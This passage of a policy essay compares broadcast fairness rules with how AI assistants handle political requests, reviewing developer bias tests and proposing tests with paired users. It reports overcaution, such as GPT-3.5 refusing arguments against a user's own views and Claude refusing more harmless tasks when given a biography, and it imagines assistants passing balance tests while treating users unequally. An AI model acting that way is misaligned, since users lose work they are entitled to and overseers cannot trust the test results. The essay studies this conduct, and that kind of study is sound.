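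Supporters of the doctrine replied that the FCC asked stations to respond to only a small fraction of complaints and hardly ever took away a licence. The FCC answered, correctly, that even a rare penalty can deter people if it would put them out of business, but this makes the size of the effect hard to measure. Much of the evidence came from broadcasters, who had an interest in getting rid of the rule, though some of it is quite specific. One Nebraska station manager said he turned down nationally produced programmes on controversial subjects, other than the network's, because he might not be able to provide the other side.

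Before a California referendum on recycling bottles, the beverage industry planned advertisements against the proposal. The industry's opponents sent telegrams to 500 stations, demanding free time from any that accepted the advertisements, and about two-thirds of the stations then refused to run the advertisements. The doctrine hadn't required stations to reject anything, but rejecting the advertisements was cheaper than running free replies. This example doesn't depend on broadcasters' accounts of their own motives.

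The best-known statistics concern what happened after the doctrine was repealed in 1987. *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (Hazlett and Sosa, 1997) found that news, talk and public-affairs formats began to gain ground on other radio formats around that year. In their 1998 article, Hazlett and Sosa report that these formats rose from 4.3% of AM formats in 1975 to 27.6% in 1995. Nearly 21 points of that rise came after 1987, so the share had grown only to about 7% by the time of the repeal. An earlier deregulation in 1981, which left the doctrine in place, had little effect.

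The main rival explanation for the rise of talk radio is competition from FM. FM sounds better, so music listeners were leaving AM, and FM overtook AM in listening in 1979. The number of FM stations doubled between 1975 and 1995. AM stations needed programming that didn't depend on sound quality, and talk was the obvious choice. Hazlett and Sosa accept that AM was better suited to talk, but argue that the repeal let stations take advantage of this. The timing supports them, since AM had been losing listeners for years before talk took off.

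On FM, informational formats rose only from 4.6% to 7.4%, less than one might expect if the doctrine had been the main thing holding back talk everywhere. But FM stations had less reason to give up music, and the industry changed how it reported FM formats, which makes the comparison rough.

The measure also misses some of what the doctrine was meant to protect. A format counted only if a station broadcast it for more than 20 hours a week. Before 1981, FCC guidelines called for AM stations to give 8% of their airtime to non-entertainment programmes, or about 13 hours a week for a station on air around the clock. A music station could drop all 13 hours without changing these figures. The figures also count formats rather than viewpoints, so 600 stations carrying the same host would look like a large gain in information. They are good evidence that stations were freer to build a schedule around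 talk after 1987, but weaker evidence that listeners heard more sides of an issue.

### Complaints as a political weapon

Both parties used the doctrine to pressure hostile broadcasters. Hazlett and Sosa, drawing largely on a 1975 book by the former CBS News president Fred Friendly, describe how Democrats organised complaints against conservative radio programmes in the early 1960s. A party-funded committee demanded free airtime to reply whenever a station broadcast an attack on President Kennedy's nuclear test-ban treaty. Before the 1964 election, the party monitored right-wing programmes and distributed a kit on how to claim reply time. The campaign produced 1,035 letters to stations and 1,678 hours of free airtime.

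Bill Ruder, an official in Kennedy's Commerce Department, later said that the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue. The Red Lion case came out of the same effort. The Democratic National Committee had ordered 50,000 copies of Cook's book in advance to make sure it was published, and helped him file his complaints. The Supreme Court seems not to have known this when it called the danger that the rules would silence stations speculative. Most of the stations that had carried Hargis dropped him.

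President Nixon's staff used similar methods on the television networks. His aide Charles Colson phoned the head of CBS about once a month, and the Republican National Committee filed a fairness complaint after CBS gave Democrats time to answer Nixon's speeches on Vietnam. The FCC ruled for the Republicans, but an appeal court overturned the decision. In 1973, CBS dropped its instant analysis of presidential speeches, although its chairman denied giving in to pressure. The network resumed it some months later.

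Some of Nixon's threats could be made without the fairness doctrine. His allies challenged the licences of Florida television stations owned by the Washington Post, which was investigating the Watergate scandal. A government that renews licences can put pressure on broadcasters under almost any vague standard, so repealing one rule removes only part of the danger.

A similar dispute arose over the equal-time rule in 2026. The FCC is reconsidering whether *The View*, an ABC daytime talk show that often criticises President Trump, counts as a news programme. ABC argues that the FCC settled this in 2002, when it exempted the show (Noveck, 2026, *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*). If the FCC withdraws the exemption, stations that air the show's interview with one candidate could have to offer equal time to that candidate's rivals.

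TechFreedom, the Authors Guild and others describe the FCC's investigation of *The View* as retaliation against speech the administration dislikes, in a filing quoted in MediaPost's *First Amendment Watchdogs Blast FCC Over 'The View' Investigation* (2026). Terry and Ugland (2026), in *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule*, argue that the FCC treats late-night television and talk radio differently. Conservatives dominate talk radio, so a rule that looks neutral could still favour them if the FCC enforces it only on television.

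*'The View' throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* (Tani, 2026) reports that the show has booked fewer candidates since February, though one would normally expect more in the months before a midterm election. One show isn't much evidence, but critics of the fairness doctrine had described this response, in which a broadcaster avoids a subject because balancing it is too risky.

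### Did repeal polarize the country?

Talk radio changed politically after 1987. Rush Limbaugh's conservative show went national in August 1988, and by 1993 it was on 610 stations, with a weekly audience of more than 17 million. Pienkny (2025), in *From the Dial to the Aisle*, counts 127 talk stations at the time of the repeal and 633 ten years later. Before 1987, Americans who heard about election campaigns on the radio were no more likely than others to be Republicans. Afterwards they were more likely to be, though this could be because Republicans chose to listen rather than because listening changed anyone's mind.

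Pienkny tried to avoid comparing places where talk radio succeeded because the locals were already turning conservative. Talk radio grew fastest in markets that had little of it in 1980, since they had more room for it, so he used each market's share of talk listening that year to predict its later growth. He then compared voting across 576 counties that contain about two-thirds of the population.

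Counties in the top quarter for predicted growth in talk radio moved 4.1 percentage points toward Republicans in presidential elections, compared with counties in the bottom quarter. The difference appeared by 1992 and lasted for decades. It was 3.9 points in Senate elections and 5.8 in House elections, although the House results were much noisier. Turnout hardly changed, which suggests that talk radio persuaded people more than it mobilised them. Predicted growth in three music formats had no similar effect.

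A shift toward one party isn't the same as polarization, since everyone could move in the same direction. Pienkny's results for candidates come closer to showing polarization. Republican House candidates became more conservative where he predicted more talk radio, while Democratic candidates showed no clear change.

The study is a working paper, and its estimates depend on the counties being alike in other ways. The counties voted similarly before 1987, which supports this assumption, but adding controls for population density, rural population and education cut the average effect on presidential voting from 5.8 points to 3.1. Pienkny also finds that deaths from alcohol, overdoses and suicide rose more in the same counties. He attributes this to talk radio too, but these places may have been declining for reasons his controls don't capture.

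Even if the estimates are right, they measure the growth of talk radio, not the effect of the repeal. The FCC repealed the doctrine everywhere on the same day, so there was no American market that kept it to compare against. Satellites had also recently made it cheap to send one show to hundreds of stations. Pienkny suggests that under the doctrine, a station with three hours of Limbaugh would have needed three hours of someone on the other side. This overstates the legal duty, because the rule never required equal time. But a station would have had to broadcast some reply, and a cautious owner might have preferred to play music.

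Partisan radio also existed under the doctrine, as the Hargis case shows. Pienkny cites a 2024 study by Engist and colleagues, which found that political radio had small conservative effects on presidential voting between 1950 and 1970. The doctrine was a condition of holding a broadcast licence, which cable channels such as Fox News don't need. Several studies have found that Fox News, which didn't start until 1996, increased the Republican vote. Keeping the doctrine might have slowed the spread of conservative talk radio, but probably wouldn't have prevented partisan cable news.

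### Due impartiality in Britain

British law requires licensed broadcasters to show *due impartiality*, and the regulator Ofcom enforces this through its Broadcasting Code. "Due" means adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme, so a report on a murder trial and a debate on taxation need different kinds of balance. Broadcasters don't have to give every view equal time or include every argument.

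The code is strictest about news. In other programmes on political controversy, presenters may express strong opinions if alternative views get an adequate hearing, either in the same programme or across a linked series. On major political matters, a broadcaster must include a suitably wide range of significant views in the programme or in clearly linked ones broadcast soon afterwards. The American doctrine was looser because a station could air the reply anywhere in its output.

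GB News, which launched in 2021 and has employed serving politicians as presenters, has tested these rules. In February 2024 it broadcast an hour-long programme in which members of the public questioned Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister. Ofcom decided that the programme had given him a mostly uncontested platform in an election year, and fined the channel £100,000.

GB News won a different case in the High Court in February 2025. Ofcom had ruled that Jacob Rees-Mogg, a Conservative MP at the time, violated the restriction on politicians reading the news when he reported breaking stories on his own show. The court held that Ofcom had wrongly applied rules for news programmes to a current-affairs programme. The ruling concerned what counts as a news programme, so it didn't remove the duty of due impartiality. Like the American dispute over *The View*, the case showed how much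 can depend on a programme's classification.

### When balance misleads

A rule that gave every view equal weight would often misinform people through *false balance*, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff published a study of 636 articles about global warming that appeared in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes could explain it, although climate scientists largely agreed on the human contribution.

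Newspapers were never subject to the fairness doctrine, so these journalists were following a professional habit, not a legal duty. The habit can mislead readers even when they know how many experts hold each view. In a 2016 experiment, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many experts were on each side of various questions. Those who also read a comment from each side were worse at distinguishing questions on which experts agreed from questions that divided them.

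British broadcasters can avoid this because the rules require only "due" impartiality. In 2017 the BBC's *Today* programme let Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor and a critic of climate policy, claim without challenge that global temperatures hadn't risen over the previous decade. Ofcom found in 2018 that the broadcast had breached its rules on accuracy. The same year, the BBC told its journalists that they didn't need a climate-change denier to balance a report. They could still cover disagreement about policy, such as how fast to cut emissions or who should pay.

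Someone still has to decide which questions the evidence has settled. The FCC avoided judging the merits of opposing views, which limited its power over political argument but also made it hard to prevent false balance. A regulator that does judge them can protect audiences from bad science, but it can also make mistakes or favour the government's view.

### One broadcast for every listener

Under the fairness doctrine, the FCC only had to ask whether a station treated the two sides fairly. It didn't have to ask whether the station treated liberal and conservative listeners differently, because a station sent the same broadcast to everyone. A Democrat and a Republican who tuned in to WGCB at the same moment heard the same attack on Fred Cook, and both would have heard his reply if they had tuned in for that.

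Anyone with a radio and a tape recorder could also collect evidence of what a station had broadcast, which helped both people with genuine grievances and those who wanted to harass a station. Hazlett and Sosa report that the Democratic National Committee, not Cook, was listening when Hargis attacked him.

The rules didn't guarantee that listeners heard both sides. Someone who always listened to Hargis and switched off afterwards could miss every reply, and the station would still have met its duty. But everyone could hear the replies on the same terms, without revealing their politics.

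An assistant answers each user separately, so the doctrine's standard of overall fairness would not detect the audience dependence described at the start. An assistant that refused mainly when users asked for arguments against their own views could still meet that standard by producing as many liberal arguments as conservative ones.

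## Should an assistant argue any side for any user?

The most defensible rule is that an assistant should argue any lawful side of a political question for whoever asks, accurately and with equal care. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they support a similar rule. Their published tests compare responses across political sides or wordings, but none compares responses to the same request from two users with different politics. Low refusal rates limit how much refusals can differ between users on average, but the gaps could still be large on particular topics, and refusal rates don't show whether some users get weaker arguments.

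### Five rules for one request

Suppose a conservative asks an assistant for the best case for gun control. What he gets depends on the rule the assistant follows.

If an assistant refuses all political advocacy, no user gets an argument. A company whose assistant talks with hundreds of millions of people could sway an election, and this rule would make that harder. OpenAI once leaned this way. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults in the first version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives examples of traits the company has trained into Claude since early 2024, including not producing rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views.

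One problem with refusing to argue is that people sometimes should change their minds. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) imagines a developer who trains a model until talking with it has no effect on how people plan to vote. The training would penalise all changes of mind, including those based on good evidence, so the model might learn to hide facts or lie to prevent them. Refusing to argue is much milder, but it also tends to leave people's views unchanged. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) called refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda", because it favours the status quo. A rule against arguing is also hard to apply. "Why do people support gun control?" sounds like a request for information, but a good answer would contain much of the same material as a case for gun control.

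If an assistant argues any lawful side in full for any user, its developer doesn't have to decide which opinions deserve a good advocate, and the user gets to read the argument as its supporters would make it. Anthropic wants Claude to pass the *Ideological Turing Test*, which means describing each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, the assistant should argue on request that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, or that OpenAI is wrong to keep some of its models closed. It should also argue that Stalin was a good leader, and OpenAI's sample answer does so while noting that his regime killed millions. When a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", the assistant should make the case for taxes, and OpenAI lists the reply "I'm not here to convince you!" as a violation.

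Arguing any side for any user gives a campaign that wants thousands of letters the same help as a voter who wants one essay, and a lawful argument can still mislead. Since people mostly ask for their own side's arguments, it would also give many of them more reasons for what they already think. Refusing some users wouldn't solve these problems, though. GPT-3.5 was most likely to answer requests that suited the user's politics.

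An assistant could instead act like a lawyer, who argues her client's side and leaves the rest to opposing counsel. It would help each user advance his own cause, so both camps would have an equally committed advocate. But a judge hears both lawyers in court, and no one hears both users' conversations with the assistant. The conservative in the example would get a refusal, or perhaps the case against gun control instead, because the assistant has decided which side he is on. A competent lawyer would serve him better by telling him what the other side is going to argue. If the assistant goes by what he asks for instead of guessing his side, it will again be arguing any side for any user.

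Another option is to add the other side to every answer, so that a conservative who asks for the case for gun control also gets the case against it. This would reach people who never ask for opposing arguments, and Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests that chatbots moderate people's choices by mentioning things they had overlooked. However, the conservative has probably heard the case against gun control already, so he would learn little. Someone who wants an op-ed would have to delete half the text. And if the evidence strongly favours one side, giving the other a matching case creates false balance. A one-line offer to argue the other side would avoid most of these problems.

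### Stray's equal approval

Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes a rule he calls *maximum equal approval*. The same percentage of people on each side of a controversial topic should agree that an assistant's answer fairly includes their view, and that percentage should be as high as possible. A developer could survey people on each side and choose the answer with the highest level of approval that all sides share. Stray compares the rule to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

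Stray developed his approach partly in response to a 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues. Conversations with several models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, although nobody had told the models to persuade them. Stray doesn't treat that shift as proof of bias, because it may have been legitimate if good arguments moved people. It wasn't legitimate if the models left out important facts or perspectives. He would distinguish these cases by surveying both sides about whether the answer was fair, which doesn't require settling who was right first.

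The two parts of the definition can conflict. Suppose 60% of gun-control supporters and 60% of opponents call one draft fair, while 90% of supporters and 65% of opponents call another fair. Strict equality favours the first draft, even though more people on both sides consider the second fair. A developer who maximised approval among the less satisfied side would choose the second.

The rule also suits open questions, such as whether gun laws should be stricter, better than it suits advocacy, because the best case for gun control isn't supposed to represent gun owners' views fairly. A developer could adapt the rule by asking supporters of gun control whether the assistant argued their side well, asking opponents the same about their side, and aiming for equal approval from both groups.

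Even then, the survey would have to show everyone the same answers. If users rated only the answers they had received, an assistant could score very well by telling each of them what they wanted to hear.

### The same request from two users

*Toward Political Neutrality in AI*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, objects to the idea of neutrality because the political spectrum has no neutral point, and a moderate view is also a political position. That makes it hard to judge whether an answer is balanced. It is less of a problem for equal treatment of users, because an auditor can check whether two people got equally good answers to the same request without deciding where the centre lies.

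The table shows what the five rules would give a conservative and a liberal who both ask for the best case for gun control.

| Rule | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all advocacy | No argument | No argument |
| Argue any lawful side for anyone | The full case | The full case |
| Argue the user's own side | A refusal, or the opposite case | The full case |
| Add the other side to every answer | Both cases | Both cases |
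| Maximum equal approval | An account both sides call fair | The same account |

An assistant that argues only for the user's own side treats a liberal and a conservative differently when they make the same request. It can still treat the two sides equally by arguing as hard for gun rights when a conservative asks as it does for gun control when a liberal asks.

### What the developers profess

Anthropic wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, to avoid volunteering political opinions, and to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says Claude should treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour, a principle it traces to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the company's intentions for the model. This principle doesn't directly address whether Claude should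 give equal help to two people who ask it to argue for the same viewpoint.

These aims partly conflict. Claude is also trained not to try to influence people's views on subjects such as abortion and gun control. A model that learned this too well might hesitate when a user asks it to argue for one side.

OpenAI's 2025 Spec came closer to covering users. In one example, two students, Mike and Maria, submit the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem. The assistant should give both the same score, because a name has no bearing on a proof. If the proof were replaced with a request for the case for gun control, and the names with party affiliations, the example would describe equal treatment of users in politics. But it is part of a rule about decisions and demographic or protected traits, and it isn't obvious that the rule extends to a user's politics.

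In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: following people's intentions, limiting harm, being honest, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and working with care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from OpenAI, explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Objectivity is still the default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that preference from what it thinks they want to hear.

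That is the closest either company comes to a rule about a user's inferred politics. It clearly forbids giving a conservative a conservative answer to an open question just because he would like it. By implication, it also forbids refusing his request for an argument in favor of gun control because he would probably dislike it. OpenAI could make this second prohibition explicit in one sentence.

A new part of the Spec covers how a model should use memories and earlier conversations. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should adapt to this context without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

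OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies against their developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's Spec. GPT-4.1 did worse on avoiding political manipulation, while OpenAI's models did better on presenting varied political opinions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 are now old, but outsiders could repeat the audit on newer models.

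### What their tests measure

Anthropic published its current test in November 2025, while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against what it calls "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). The test contains 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 American political topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposing perspectives, such as a persuasive essay for a policy and another against it. Some pairs ask for stories or jokes.

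Claude Sonnet 4.5, the grader, compared the two replies in each pair on qualities such as evidence and persuasiveness, then chose whether one was better or the two were similarly helpful. Anthropic's technical description, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, counts a pair as even-handed when the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half. The grader also rated each reply from 1 to 5 for refusal and for how much it acknowledged opposing views. A 4 or 5 counted as a refusal or as acknowledging opposing views.

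| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Almost 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%. Anthropic tested both models without a system prompt but gave Claude its own, which asks for even-handedness, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. In April 2026 it reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

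The middle column is hard to interpret because Anthropic presents a high figure as a sign that a model considers counterarguments, but calls the same thing hedging in its technical description. A top rating means the reply hedges so much that its position is hard to make out. A high number would suit someone who wanted a balanced overview, but might not suit someone who wanted the best case for one side.

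The graders agreed fairly well. GPT-5 reached the same verdict on even-handedness as Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between people on a similar task. But most pairs are even-handed, so graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.55, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The 92% agreement and the kappa of 0.55 together imply that graders would have agreed on about 82% of pairs by chance alone.

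In an appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic explains that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed pairs in which both sides got a helpful answer but one answer was clearly more persuasive or better supported. It also passed some pairs in which one reply only said that the issue was complex. Claude graded both kinds as failures. So a model can argue better for one side even when it refuses neither, and a lenient grader can miss the difference.

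OpenAI's test from October 2025 asks about 500 questions, and GPT-5 scores each reply from 0 to 1 for bias. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user didn't ask for that
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The older model o3 had the worst average score, 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Refusals were rare. Strongly worded liberal questions made the models less objective than strongly worded conservative ones did.

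OpenAI also applied the method to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of replies showed signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, but if about 4% of replies were political, roughly the share of political conversations in Zu's logs, fewer than 0.25% of those replies would show signs of bias. However, the grader scored each reply separately, so it could miss important differences between replies that each look reasonable, such as giving a liberal six arguments for gun control and a conservative three.

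Neither company's test varies who the user is while keeping the request the same. Anthropic's test includes phrasings that people with different leanings might use, but the leaning changes along with the side requested. When an anonymous user asks for an essay against gun control, one would naturally guess that he opposes it. If the model makes the same inference, the paired prompts mostly compare one congenial request with another. The invented assistant described earlier, which refused 10% of congenial requests and 90% of uncongenial ones, would then refuse each side 10% of the time and appear even-handed.

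### What a 3% refusal rate rules out

A low overall refusal rate still puts a ceiling on how differently an assistant can treat two groups. Suppose it refuses 3% of requests on average and half its users are liberal and half conservative, with both groups making equally many requests. If it refuses liberals at rate *L* and conservatives at rate *C*, then

$$\frac{L + C}{2} = 3\%, \quad \text{so} \quad L + C = 6\%$$

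Neither refusal rate can be below zero, so the gap can't exceed 6 percentage points, and reaches that only if the assistant refuses one group 6% of the time and never refuses the other. The limit would be 10 points at Claude Opus 4.1's 5% rate and 18 at Llama 4's 9%. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5's gap between congenial and uncongenial borderline requests was 30 points, so a 6-point limit is reassuring. If a full argument moves a listener 8.5 points and a refusal doesn't move them, a 6-point gap would mean that the disfavoured group's requests move listeners about 0.5 points less on average.

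The largest possible gap in refusal rates is wider when the disfavoured group is smaller. If that group makes up a share *s* of requests and the overall refusal rate is 3%, the gap can be as large as 3% divided by *s*. In the GPT-4 search experiment, only about one in five one-sided queries went against the user's own view. With that share, an assistant could refuse 15% of requests that went against the user's view and none that supported it, and still refuse only 3% overall.

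An assistant's average refusal rate can also be low even if it often refuses requests on a few topics. If users were evenly split on each of the 150 topics in Anthropic's test, and asked equally often for arguments for and against, half of all requests would be for the side the user opposes. An assistant could refuse all such requests on nine topics, answer everything else, and still average 3%, because half of nine is 3% of 150. If gun control were one of the nine, a conservative who wanted the best case for it would never get it.

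All this assumes that the 3% average holds for users who have revealed their politics, but Anthropic measured it for users who had revealed nothing. An assistant might refuse more often when it has that information. Anthropic's scoring may also understate refusals that affect only one side. The technical description mentions averaging the refusal probabilities within each pair before it mentions the cutoff of one half. If Anthropic applied the cutoff after averaging, a pair with one complete refusal and one full answer would average about one half, and some of those pairs would count as no refusal. The even-handedness score should detect these pairs, but the 3% would be too low.

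A limit on refusals also does not limit differences in quality. In the debater experiments, restricting AI to short, slow replies reduced its effect by 4.2 points. If an assistant never refused but always gave similarly restricted answers to uncongenial requests, the loss would be about eight times that from a 6-point refusal gap.

### Facts, motives and wording

Arguing any side for anyone is hardest to defend when the side depends on a false claim. A letter against a carbon tax is ordinary advocacy, but it would mislead its readers if it claimed that the planet isn't warming. Under the 2025 Spec, the assistant should answer factual questions with the answer that has the strongest scientific support, and give views attention in proportion to how widely people accept them and how good the evidence is. OpenAI's model answer on Stalin suggests handling requests that mix facts and values by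 making the argument and stating the awkward fact. Whatever the assistant decides, a climate sceptic and a climate scientist who send the same request should get the same treatment. Gemma failed this test in Timoneda's audit when it withheld its view of climate change mainly from sceptics.

One side of a legitimate debate can also have better evidence than the other. Anthropic's grader compares the evidence offered for each side, so an honest assistant would lose points on any such topic. Its developer could raise the score by padding the weaker case or weakening the stronger one, which would leave users worse off. Comparing two users who make the same request doesn't create this incentive, because both should get the same argument, however strong or weak it is.

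An assistant may also suspect some users of bad faith. The 2025 Spec says it should assume good intentions when a user's purpose is unclear and refuse when he states an illicit one. For example, it should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb if the user asks a geometry question, but not if he says he wants help building the bomb. A user's party affiliation isn't a stated purpose. A conservative may want the case for gun control so that he can mock it, but mockery is lawful and common in politics.

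Anthropic's election tests suggest that a model can usually recognise abuse from what a user asks it to do, without considering the user's party. One test mixed 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, with 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. Their scores fell to 94% and 90% in longer simulated conversations that copied the tactics of covert influence campaigns.

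Some users just want agreement. A user who writes "Give me the best reasons I'm right about gun control" is explicitly requesting one side, and the assistant should write it. If the user instead asks "Am I right about gun control?", they are requesting an assessment, and the 2026 Spec's rule against inferring a preferred perspective applies. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An assistant makes both mistakes if it withholds the case for gun control because it assumes a conservative can't really want it.

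Standing instructions complicate this. Suppose a user tells his assistant to answer from a conservative point of view, and months later asks for the best case for gun control. The 2025 Spec lets a later instruction override an earlier one from the same person, so he should get the case he asked for. The question is harder when the instruction comes from a business that has built an app on the model. OpenAI lets such businesses have the assistant argue against affirmative action, for instance, and acknowledges that users may not know about it. Anthropic also doesn't require businesses that build on Claude to follow its standards of even-handedness. An openly partisan app is much like a partisan newspaper, but if the business hides its instructions, users have no reason to look elsewhere.

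Adapting the wording to the reader is often helpful. OpenAI's standard lets a model mirror the user's tone but requires its reasoning, coverage and facts to stay neutral. A reviewer could check this by listing the claims and evidence in the replies to two users and seeing whether the lists match, even if one reply is chattier. *Moral reframing* falls between changing the tone and changing the substance, because an argument for gun control that appeals to tradition gives different reasons from one that appeals to equality. This seems acceptable if the facts are the same, neither version is weaker, and either user can get the other version by asking. It is unacceptable when the assistant drops the best argument because it expects the user to dislike it.

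### Hiding who is asking

The most direct fix would be to decide whether to answer before the assistant receives any information about the user. Most assistants make that decision and write the reply in a single process, but a developer could use two models instead. One would decide whether to answer based only on the text of the request, and the other would write the reply with access to the user's profile and earlier messages.

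No one seems to have tested hiding the user's biography from the system that decides whether to refuse political requests, but indirect evidence supports the idea. GPT-3.5 refused the same request at different rates depending on the biography, and a system without the biography couldn't have made that distinction. In Yildirim's tests, even a bland biography made Claude Opus 4.5 refuse more harmless tasks, which suggests that hiding irrelevant details could reduce mistaken refusals generally.

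The separation would be imperfect. The wording of a request, such as "illegal immigrants", can hint at the user's politics, and rewriting it in neutral language could change its meaning. Hiding all other context would also hide real warnings, such as an earlier message about harassing a neighbour. The developer could let the gatekeeper see statements of intent but not political views, but whatever system sorted one from the other could make biased mistakes too. The model that writes the reply would also still have information about the user, and it could follow the order to answer but produce a weak reply.

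### Testing with paired users

A tester could catch that by sending the same request twice, once as an apparent liberal and once as an apparent conservative, and comparing the replies. Li and colleagues' experiment shows that this method can detect large differences in refusals, and Timoneda's scripted conversations offer a more natural way for users to reveal their politics.

Anthropic already has most of what it would need. Its 1,350 pairs contain 2,700 requests, and sending each from both kinds of user would produce 2,700 congenial and 2,700 uncongenial replies. By a standard calculation, about 1,140 replies of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 2% and 4%. Somewhat more would be needed because requests on the same topic tend to get similar treatment, but the existing set is probably large enough. The grader could also compare the two replies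 to each request without knowing which user got which. The grader would need clear instructions to look for differences in evidence and persuasiveness, given how GPT-5 handled unequal pairs.

The result would need to include the refusal rates as well as the gap between them, because an assistant that refused everybody would show no gap. Having outsiders run the test would also help. In April 2026 Anthropic was working with three outside groups, including a think tank at Vanderbilt University, to review how its models handle free expression, and a test with paired users would fit into that review.

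If a test finds the problem, a developer could try to correct it by rewarding the model during training for giving both users equally good answers. There doesn't appear to be any published evidence on whether this works for political requests, or whether the model would stay consistent when users reveal their politics more subtly than in the test.

### Telling users what is missing

An assistant could also be open about what it leaves out. Under the 2025 Spec, it should already do this when hidden instructions prevent it from answering as asked. For example, if a business has told the assistant to use only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, it should mention that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. A political equivalent would be to say "I've left out the strongest arguments for this position" and then tell the user where to find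 them.

The evidence that this would help comes mainly from Chandra and colleagues' simulation, in which knowing about the selection only partly protected users.

Disclosure works best when the assistant is following a rule it can state. As far as anyone knows, nobody wrote a rule telling GPT-3.5 to refuse gun-control requests from conservatives. A model also has no access to the answer it would have given another user, and its account of its own reasons may be wrong. The 2026 Spec may also hinder disclosure. According to Mowshowitz's summary, it has the model work information about a user into its replies silently or naturally where possible. That makes conversation smoother, but the user may not notice that their politics affected the answer.

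Disclosure would be more reliable if it came from the product instead of the model. The app could show which stored facts about the user went into a reply and offer a button to answer again without them. A conservative who got a thin case for gun control could then compare the two answers.

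## Should governments require political even-handedness from assistants?

A legal duty to balance political answers would be a poor remedy for refusals that depend on the user's politics. An assistant could treat both sides equally in its answers and still refuse some users because of their politics, and American courts would probably strike down the law. The American, European and Chinese rules written or proposed so far don't directly address such refusals. Governments could do more good, at less risk, by holding developers to their public promises and protecting outsiders who test assistants with pairs of users who differ in their politics.

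### Do the reasons for regulating broadcasters carry over?

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine because there weren't enough radio frequencies for everyone who wanted to broadcast. One company's chatbot doesn't interfere with another's, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloadable model.

Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model. Starting a big-city newspaper was also too expensive for almost everyone, but the Supreme Court considered that barrier in 1974 and still refused to let Florida make newspapers print replies. It was more flexible about cable television in 1997, when it upheld a rule requiring cable systems to carry local stations, partly because the cable operator usually controlled the only line into a subscriber's home. By contrast, someone whose assistant refuses a request can open another one in a minute, although stored memories and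 the default assistant on a phone make people less likely to switch.

The government could also attach conditions to the valuable public licences that broadcasters received. Assistants need no such licence, so the government has similar leverage mainly when it is the customer.

Market concentration is a closer parallel, since a few companies' decisions affect hundreds of millions of people. In a joint comment to regulators, the digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) accept that this concern is real but argue for enforcing competition law rather than supervising what assistants write.

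It is also less clear who is speaking through an assistant than it was in broadcasting, where a station manager decided what to air. An op-ed written with an assistant reflects the developer's training and the user's choice of position, and the user publishes it under her own name. A law that made the assistant add the other side would interfere with her speech as well as the developer's. A user who asks the assistant to convince her, however, is the audience rather than a speaker. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, argues that the First Amendment protects both AI companies and their users, to varying degrees. The amendment protects them only against the government, so a user has no constitutional claim against a company whose assistant refuses her request.

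### Compelled replies and editorial choices

The 1974 case, *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, began when the newspaper published editorials against Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the Florida legislature. State law entitled him to a free reply in equal space. The Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down. It said that the law might lead editors to avoid controversy, and that the government may not take over an editor's choice of what to print, even if printing the reply costs the newspaper nothing. A law requiring an assistant to follow every political argument with the opposing one would have the same two problems.

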